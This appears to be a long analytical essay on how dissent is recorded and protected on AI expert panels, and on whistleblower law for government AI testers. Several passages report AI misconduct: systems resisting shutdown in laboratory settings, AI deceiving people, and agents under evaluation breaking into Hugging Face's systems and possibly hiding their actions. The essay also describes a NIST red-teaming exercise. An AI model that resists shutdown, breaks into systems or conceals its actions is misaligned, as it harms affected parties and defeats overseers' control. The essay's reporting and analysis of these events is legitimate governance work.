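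The 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general picked them from over 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay voted against, as did the United States, which considered the panel an overreach by the UN, although two of the members are American. Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who had called the ethicists on the EU's earlier expert group a fig leaf, is also a member.

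The resolution covers conflicts of interest and geographical balance at length, but it doesn't specify how members should settle or record a disagreement. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments adopted a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

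A plenary of member governments decides the IPCC's rules of procedure, while the UN AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must work out their own. This makes the panel more independent of governments than the IPCC's authors are, but a member who disagrees with the other 39 has no rule to appeal to.

An earlier proposal would have provided for dissent by states and advisers, but not by scientists. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that an expert committee of 15 to 20 people write the annual report and a council of 40 member states approve it. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. Panels of industry and civil society advisers could also add footnotes if all their members agreed.

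Morse and colleagues compared the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties. The idea is sensible because a government that can easily register an objection has less reason to hold up the whole report. Austria and Tuvalu used footnotes in roughly this way at the IPCC's Bangkok session. The experts would have had only a "norm" of including all credible positions, so if 27 states voted to soften a finding, the scientists who wrote it would have had no footnote in which to object.

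The General Assembly adopted neither the council of states nor the footnotes. It could have given the 40 experts the right to add their own footnotes, which would have had few drawbacks.

### Four months to a report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Its first report was due in Geneva in early July. Bengio described to the General Assembly how the members had prepared it, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). They formed seven working groups, on subjects from economics to child safety, and each member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. At a retreat in Madrid in April, they added a smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, to make urgent editorial decisions. Any member could attend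 its weekly meetings.

A small editing group can gain a lot of power when time is short, as happened with the Academy's 1980 report on radiation. The UN panel's open meetings and weekly plenaries guarded against this better, at least for members who could spare the time, but many were already in two or three meetings a week. Bengio said the panel might arrange to consult outside experts later, so the first report seems to have had no outside review comparable to what the National Academies require.

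The EU's delegate asked at the same meeting how the panel settled scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a disclaimer that its content represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The disclaimer is much like the general notice in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. It gives each member some protection, because any of them can later say they didn't endorse a particular sentence, but readers can't tell from it which sentences those are.

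### The critics in Umeå

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized it on this point. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that the panel had played down their disagreement when it should have highlighted it. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. She was also one of the two members who had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group in 2018 if its passage on long-term risk stayed in.

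The paper slightly overstated the case. It put the words "no member endorses every point" in quotation marks, which would mean that every member rejects something, but the panel had written only that it didn't expect complete endorsement. The paper also said that the panel's mandate is explicitly to document disagreements as well as consensus. The panel describes its mandate that way, but the resolution calls only for a synthesis and analysis of existing research.

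The panel did report some disagreement in the field. In a chapter on gaps in the evidence, it explains that economists' forecasts differ widely because they assume different rates of AI adoption by firms and different numbers of new tasks. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether most of the existing ways of governing AI work. This is useful, and more than the critics gave the panel credit for, but it covers what scientists in general don't know and doesn't reveal any question on which the members had evidence and still disagreed.

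Panel members who expect very different rates of AI progress could sign the same confident sentence. In its summary, for example, the panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend continues for three years, a doubling time of four months multiplies that length by 512 (2⁹), while one of seven months multiplies it by about 35 (2^(36/7)).

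Tucker and colleagues raise this finding for a different reason. The panel warns that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but the critics think it relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. The complaint is only partly fair for this number, because the panel's references for it include work by METR, a non-profit evaluator that is independent of the companies but depends on them for some of its access to models. The critics are right that the panel should have explained how it weighs evidence from companies.

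The critics also thought that the report concentrates on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and gives much less space to existing harms and inequality. The report's outline doesn't really support this. Of the eight main findings, four concern the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, unequal access to it, or what countries need to benefit from it. Two concern advancing capabilities and AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little supervision. The critics could fairly say that nobody outside the panel knows how the members ranked these subjects. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel as a whole had chosen the seven working groups' themes because they were the most pressing for policy, but that doesn't explain how the panel decided which themes were most pressing.

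Bengio's dual role also makes the two international reports less independent of each other. The UN panel cites the safety report that he chairs for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must make decisions about AI before the evidence is good or risk acting too late. The idea may well be correct, but a minister who finds it in both reports shouldn't assume that two groups of scientists reached it independently.

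Tucker and colleagues made five proposals, the first three for the panel itself:

- Publish a method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.
- Publish records of the deliberations and the responses to expert comments.
- Present competing scientific views with the reasons for each, and state how confident the panel is in them.
- Publish members' interests and the donors' amounts and conditions, with a standing committee to handle conflicts.
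- Pool the funding, and separate the panel's scientific work from the UN office that coordinates its staff.

The third proposal would make the most difference to readers. The second could do some harm, because members change their minds more easily in private. Instead, the panel could follow the IPCC and publish drafts, comments and responses once a report is finished. None of the five proposals would give a member the right to a signed separate statement. A panel could carry out the third by attributing views to "some experts" and "other experts", and a dissenter might still not recognise her own argument.

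### Whether the report is a floor

Ressa described the drawbacks of consensus more openly than the report does. She told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost", because 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". She added that governments should treat the report as the minimum level of the panel's concern.

If every member had to accept every sentence, the least worried member could veto anything stronger, and the text would express the minimum that all 40 believed. But the panel claims only broad consensus. Suppose that 32 members think some danger is grave, eight think it overblown, and the report calls it grave. The 32 believe the danger is at least that serious, but the eight think the report overstates it. Without knowing where members disagreed, a reader can't tell which sentences everyone accepted and which ones a minority put up with.

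Ressa also said that national differences had been easy to overcome, and that the members had started as strangers and were leaving as friends. That may well be true, but Beatty and Moore's account of consensus implies that a member who had lost an argument would be a better witness to this than a co-chair.

The two co-chairs released a joint personal message with the report, in which they could say more than the report did. The UN posted it on the same web page. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, they wrote that the race for advantage in AI was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" and called AI "a weapon and a tool of domination" in the making. The panel had promised in its summary to avoid undue optimism or pessimism, and its mandate excludes military AI.

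The message was open and signed, and quite close in form to a separate statement. The other 38 members could have been offered the same space. A reader of the UN's page could learn that the two leaders were more alarmed than the agreed text reflected, but not whether any member was less alarmed.

The co-chairs emphasised slightly different things. In statements that the United Nations (2026) issued on the day, Bengio stressed the growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, and said there is no scientific guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm. Ressa made a more political complaint, that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits. These statements are compatible, but they suggest different priorities for a government with limited time.

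### The brief on loss of control

In their July report, the panel's members wrote that "in laboratory settings" AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about this break-in.

The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief. Researchers had long warned that three things together could lead to loss of control: a goal that people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now occurred in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in charge.

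The brief comes closer than the July report to what the critics had asked for, because it sets out two readings of the same event. The first, which the panel calls the default interpretation, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards had fallen behind the agents' abilities. The second, graver reading is that current training methods may lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The two readings can both be true, but they call for different remedies, since better security would fix most of the first problem and perhaps little of the second.

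Two members quoted in the release differ in emphasis. Bengio says the incident raises serious questions about how companies train AI agents. Qinghua Lu, an Australian specialist in AI engineering, begins by saying that "we are not starting from zero", since aviation and medicine have learned to manage dangerous systems with incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. She adds that these practices may not be enough. This is hardly a dispute, but it reveals more about individual members' thinking than the July report did.

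The incident could also have tested the panel members' predictions. In the spring, some members may have argued that such behaviour would soon appear outside laboratories, while others may have doubted it. But the UN panel's July report included only what members agreed on, so readers cannot use the incident to judge whose warnings to take more seriously next time. The 1980 radiation report recorded its members' disagreement, which later allowed readers to see that Edward Radford's estimate was much better than Harald Rossi's.

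### What UN panel members may say in public

A member who wants to disagree openly must follow the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which also apply to outside experts who carry out tasks for the organisation. Members may keep their personal views, but they must avoid any public statement that may reflect badly on their integrity, independence or impartiality. They also may not share non-public information they have only because of their position, even after they leave.

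The regulations allow exceptions only with permission from whoever appointed the expert. For members of the AI panel, that is the General Assembly, which has 193 member states. A scientist seems unlikely to ask it for permission to describe a disagreement over one paragraph.

A member of the UN panel can probably write an article saying that the published report overstates or understates some risk. The impartiality rule is vague enough to make a cautious person hesitate, but the co-chairs' message suggests that the UN tolerates strong opinions, at least from co-chairs. However, a member can't reveal that colleagues removed a warning from an earlier draft. Thomas Metzinger was able to make that complaint about the EU's guidelines because his group had published its draft, whereas the UN panel's first public text was the finished report.

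The resolution contains no procedure for dismissing members before their three years are up, so a dissenter is safer than the American vaccine advisers were, but could still be denied reappointment. The General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of the whole panel at a review planned for 2027, when a government annoyed by a report could press its objections.

### Disclosure of members' interests

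Conflicts of interest bear on dissent too, because readers can judge an objection better if they know who pays the objector. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. That is a tenth of the panel, whereas industry as a whole made up half of the EU's earlier expert group. The count of four leaves out consultancies, research grants and shares, which may matter just as much.

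Both the EU's delegate and the Umeå researchers asked how the panel manages such interests. The United Nations answers that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that this helps keep their advice impartial. The resolution requires disclosure with the nomination and continuously afterward, but it doesn't require anyone to publish what is disclosed. Under the 2002 regulations, any financial statements that the secretary-general requests stay confidential.

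The regulations are stricter than the UN's answer suggests. A member may not hold a financial interest in a business that could benefit from the member's position on the panel. A member who does must sell the interest or step aside from the matter. The secretary-general decides whether there is a conflict, after consulting the General Assembly. Read strictly, the rule could apply to a member who owns shares in an AI company and helps write about regulating it. If the UN enforces the rule, it could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often members have stepped aside.

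Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of capture. They want itemised, publicly searchable declarations like those of the European Medicines Agency. They also object that the report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The UN has a better answer on government influence. It says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the staff don't direct the scientific work. The staff who help with editing and drafting belong administratively to the United Nations University but answer to the panel on content.

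### Thirty-one votes for an alert

The EU's scientific panel has a narrower job. The AI Act of 2024 created it to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties for the developer. The alert must include the facts and the reasons for it.

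The panel can have up to 60 members. When every seat is filled, an alert needs 31 votes, a request for information from a company needs 20, and a request for a hearing needs 3. Half the panel can therefore believe a model is dangerous and still be unable to send an alert. If 12 members are absent or step aside because of a conflict of interest, an alert still needs 31 votes, which is about 65% of the remaining 48 members.

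The lower threshold for requesting information is a good idea. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups often chose badly when the decisive facts were scattered among their members. Twenty members who suspect a problem can request documents that might persuade another eleven. But the request goes through the Commission, which may put it to the company if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, but can also decline.

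An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act either. After informing the board that represents the member states, it may demand documents, test the model and, in a serious case, have it restricted or withdrawn from the market.

Since an alert only starts an assessment, a simple majority may be too demanding. Suppose missing a real danger would do 100 times as much harm as investigating a harmless model. An investigation is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1% (1 in 101). A member who thinks the chance is 10% should vote for the alert, even though she expects the model to be safe. If members vote on whether they believe the model is dangerous, they will send far too few alerts. The Act's phrase "reason to suspect" supports the lower standard, but each member has to interpret it. However, an office that received an alert every month would soon stop taking them seriously,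 and companies would complain, with some justification, about investigations based on a hunch.

How the panel treats members who lose a vote depends on its rules of procedure. The European Union's implementing regulation, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), requires members to adopt these rules by simple majority, "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat", and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover how the panel carries out its tasks, how it applies principles such as independence, and how it votes. The regulation neither requires nor forbids rules that let a member attach a minority opinion to an alert or that make the panel explain why an alert failed. The AI Office receives the alerts and also provides the secretariat, so the panel can't adopt such rules without the office's agreement.

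The regulation also mentions voting by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This is convenient for 60 people in different countries, but it counts members who haven't read the text as supporters, so the result is a poor guide to what the experts think.

Members must keep information they obtain through their work confidential. This is reasonable when a company has handed over details of how its model could be misused. But a member who sees alarming test results and then loses the vote 30 to 30 can't publish her strongest evidence. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts, including failed ones, so outsiders may never learn that half the panel wanted to send a warning. The EU is more open than the UN in one respect, because each expert on its panel must make a public declaration of interests.

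The table sets the three panels side by side. For the safety report it follows the 2024 procedures.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the text | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | A majority of members, for an alert |
| Who may record dissent | Advisers nominated by governments, but not the writers | No stated right for anyone | No right required by the regulation |
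| Where dissent appears | A footnote or an appendix | No set place; the co-chairs issued a separate message | No set place |
| Publishing outside | The procedures don't address it | Personal views, but no unpublished information | Nothing that relies on confidential information |

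## Unpublished government AI tests and the legal protection of objectors, 2024–2026

Members of the EU panel can at least dispute the test results they receive. When a government agency tests AI systems and does not publish the results, outside experts may not know there are results to dispute. This happened in the United States in 2024 and, on a larger scale, in 2026. The scientists who ran the tests know what was withheld, and how much they risk by revealing it depends largely on who employs them.

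### A red-teaming exercise near Washington

In October 2024 a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, hosted a two-day exercise in "red teaming", in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the testers had qualified in an online round that autumn. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and the organisers picked the team from the 30 highest scorers among 457 entrants. Meta, the video company Synthesia, Cisco's Robust Intelligence and a smaller firm called Anote supplied the systems.

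The exercise aimed to find weaknesses in the four companies' products and to see whether AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for this kind of testing. NIST had published the guide only that July.

The testers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a story that WIRED broke in August 2025. They also found that the guide defined some of its risks too vaguely to test for. The second finding was probably more useful because many companies use the guide, whereas a particular weakness can be fixed by the company whose product has it. When a category is vague, two honest testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

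The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed, how serious the successes were, and how they divided among the four companies. NIST did publish such details for the online round, in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues tested seven applications from five organisations on harmless tasks, such as getting a television guide to give away a plot. In one calibrated set of 267 judgements, NIST (2025) counted 49 broken rules, or 18%.

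### The report that never came out

One of the Arlington testers complained in *unofficial publication*, a post on a Williams College website in September 2025, that "the report we wrote" had never appeared, adding that "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". NIST doesn't seem to have released the report since. Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise a year after it took place. They mentioned "scientifically significant results" but gave none, and called the agency behind it "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they had named NIST as their partner in the online round.

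Anonymous sources told WIRED that NIST withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to publish such work even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate and tobacco. One participant suspected that the new government's hostility to diversity programmes was the reason. Another theory was that officials had lost interest in everyday harms and cared mainly about weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder reported that NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, while WIRED said they had not responded.

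If the sources are right, officials who still worked for Biden withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. Nobody has reported that the incoming administration ordered them to. Later events partly justified the officials' worry. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. But the administration also called for more red teaming in the plan, and NIST published its report on the online round that November, so the administration evidently didn't object to this kind of test.

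Innocent explanations are also possible. Changes of government delay many documents, and a list of working attacks could help people misuse the systems. That risk would justify cutting the attacks from the report, but NIST could still have published the criticism of its guide. This was probably suppression, though the evidence for the motive comes from anonymous sources, and a written explanation from NIST might change that conclusion.

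The companies were free to discuss the tests publicly, and Synthesia announced that its platform had been "very resilient" to the attacks. Nobody can check that claim without the report, though it may well be true.

### Who decides what government testers publish

NIST has had a separate unit for testing advanced AI since 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and Congress has never permanently established it in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026.

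Outsiders know little about what these agreements allow the centre to publish. The first two date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access and joint research with Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not specify who controls the results. The American and British institutes did publish a joint report on an Anthropic model that November, and CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, but the public had seen only a small share.

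Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator and said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. It keeps the details of its methods secret to prevent manipulation of the tests, which is scientifically sound because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. But the publication policy doesn't specify who selects the results, and a minister could withhold an awkward one without breaking the policy.

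Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colours. Later reports named the models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing the institute's findings. No British result is known to have been withheld or altered, though a policy of selective publication would make such a case hard to notice.

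Both institutes also depend on the companies they test. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British researchers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models with the guardrails removed, according to CyberScoop. A company that dislikes what the testers publish can refuse such access in the future. Companies also describe some government findings in the documents they issue with new models, so the public may learn of a government test from the company being tested.

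Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testers may have found fewer, since the British institute has roughly six to eight times as much money, or they may have found some that neither they nor the companies made public.

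### The publishing halt of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website without explanation, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while the president's staff finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

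The same article, published in June, also reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the order. The testing continued. The article's sources were anonymous, but the reports did stop, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The halt was still in place in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent director. The White House had removed one in April after a few days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. Critics feared that officials would now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president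 might bring the centre more money and influence.

The centre did release a draft guide for public comment in late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra help a system gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with tools such as a search engine. Scientists can therefore read how the government thinks such tests should work, but not what its own tests of new models have found.

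A ban on all such reports differs from withholding only bad results, because it also stops reassuring ones. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help an attacker. But the ban isn't based on scientific quality, and it covers far more than dangerous details. CAISI used to publish comparisons of models' abilities, most of which would be of little use to an attacker. The ban suppresses findings on partly legitimate grounds. Nobody has documented a case in which officials changed a result.

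The halt also makes it harder to judge decisions based on the tests. In 2026 the government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI's staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier, but their results had little influence. Outsiders can't compare the decision with those results, just as Congress couldn't compare Nixon's support for the supersonic transport with his own advisers' report.

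The legal remedy that eventually led to that report's release has been slow here too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. But in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

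### A deleted finding under American law

When an agency won't publish its work, the only remaining source is someone who has seen it. Suppose a government panel drafts a finding that an AI model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and an official deletes it from the final report without a scientific reason. One member keeps the draft, tells someone outside the panel, and loses her seat.

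An objector has the best protection if she is a federal employee. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 specifically covers censorship of science, which it defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". She must also reasonably believe that the censorship breaks a law or is, or will cause, one of a few serious wrongs, such as gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Proof that an official suppressed a finding is therefore not enough by itself.

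The objector needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. This standard suits disputes that may take decades to settle. The requirement that the danger be "specific" is harder to meet. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen, and that a danger that could arise only in speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. Many warnings about AI concern unlikely disasters at an unknown date. Even if a panel had good reason to report a 1% chance of catastrophe, a judge could find the danger too speculative to protect the member who disclosed it. She might have a stronger case if she argued that the official abused his authority.

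A federal employee may take such evidence to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the material is classified. Even then, she can go to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. Test results often contain a company's trade secrets, and it is a crime for federal employees to reveal these without legal authority, so she would be wise to start with the inspector general. If her agency allows differing professional opinions, she could also file one to put her objection on record.

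A federal employee whose agency punishes her for objecting can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, and after 120 days she can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board. President Trump dismissed the special counsel and a member of the board in 2025, and the board then spent months without enough members to decide appeals. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes some employees, including those in policy-making jobs and the staff of intelligence agencies.

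That last exclusion could come to affect the government's AI testers. The Associated Press reports that Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force. NIST's testers still work for the Commerce Department. If the government moved them to Clayton's office, they would lose the 2012 act's protection and come under narrower rules, which protect reports to inspectors general and Congress but not to the press.

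Suppose instead that the objector is a university professor who gives the panel a few days a year. Outside experts on federal advisory committees usually serve as "special government employees", a category that exists mainly to apply ethics rules to them. It is unclear whether the 2012 act covers them, and even less clear whether losing an unpaid seat would count as punishment under it. Members who represent an industry or a campaign group aren't government employees. Elin Betanzo's lawsuit over her seat on the EPA's water council may clarify how far the constitutional right to free speech protects panel members. But she had signed a public declaration, and a court may be less sympathetic to someone who shared a confidential draft.

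A member of a National Academies committee isn't a federal appointee. But if her university receives federal grants, a separate law forbids the university to punish her for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger. The law doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper, and it can't restore her place on the committee.

### The same deletion in Britain, the UN and the EU

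In Britain the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects "workers" who reveal dangers to health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of such dangers. Staff of the AI Security Institute are civil servants, so the Act covers them. However, it does not protect a disclosure if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence. Members of scientific advisory committees are normally office-holders or volunteers, so they are not workers in the ordinary legal sense.

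Judges have started to widen the definition. In 2019 the Supreme Court extended the protection to a district judge, Claire Gilham, because excluding judges violated her human rights. In 2024 an employment appeal tribunal told a lower tribunal to reconsider whether the same reasoning could cover Nigel MacLennan, an unpaid trustee of the British Psychological Society. A scientific adviser could make a similar argument, but it might not succeed. Without the protection, she has only the code of practice. Under the code, she may ask the committee to record her concern but must not discuss its confidential business with the media.

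The UN's policy against retaliation covers staff, interns, UN volunteers, contractors and consultants. Members of its AI panel aren't on the list unless the UN has engaged them as consultants. They can't use the UN's internal tribunals, which hear cases from staff, and the UN has immunity in national courts.

Unlike the others, they are protected by a 1946 convention that bars lawsuits against UN experts over what they say or write in the course of their mission. In 1999 the International Court of Justice upheld this immunity for Param Cumaraswamy, a UN investigator whom companies in Malaysia had sued for defamation over a magazine interview. An AI company would therefore find it difficult to sue a panel member over a finding in the report. But the secretary-general largely decides whether particular words were part of the mission, and he is unlikely to decide that a leaked draft was.

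The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers an unusually broad range of people, including volunteers and unpaid trainees, but it protects them only when they report breaches of certain EU laws. Deleting a sentence from an advisory report probably doesn't breach any of those laws. The rules that protect the European Commission's own employees don't cover outside experts. A member of the EU's AI panel would therefore have a duty of confidentiality with no clear right to an exception.

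### What company employees get

Suppose instead that the member works for an AI company in California, and managers delete the same finding from its published risk report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Deleting the finding could therefore itself be illegal, but no comparable law prohibits a government from deleting a finding from its own report.

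SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

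The law doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and an engineer in another department who happened to find the deleted finding would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel through which people with a professional connection to an AI developer can report breaches of the AI Act, including anonymously. The EU whistleblower directive has protected them from retaliation for these reports since August 2026. Unpaid advisers to AI companies in the EU may now have better protection than those who advise the Commission.

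Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't make them sign these rights away. Because the danger must be specific, the bill might exclude reports about the same unlikely disasters as the 2012 act, and it would not protect a professor serving on a government panel.

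The table follows the member through each system.

| Her position | Whom she can tell with protection | Where she is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | Anyone, unless a statute or classification forbids it | If the danger seems remote, or her job is in policy or intelligence |
| Outside expert on a US federal committee | Unclear | Probably if she loses her seat |
| National Academies member at a university with federal grants | Congress, an inspector general and some other officials | If she loses her seat or goes to the press |
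| British scientific adviser | Nobody, unless a tribunal extends the law to her | If she loses her seat |
| UN panel member | Nobody, under the policy on retaliation | If she leaks a draft or isn't reappointed |
| EU panel member | Nobody, if no EU law was breached | If she reveals confidential material |
| Risk assessor at a Californian AI company | The attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager | If she goes to the press |
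| Employee or adviser of an AI company in the EU | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | If no law was breached |

Even a court that sided with an unpaid panel member could do little for her. Whistleblower laws mainly restore jobs and lost pay, and she has no pay to lose. By the time she won, the report would have been out for a year or more without the finding. A right to print a separate statement would help her more than a right to sue, because she could use it before publication and wouldn't have to leak anything.
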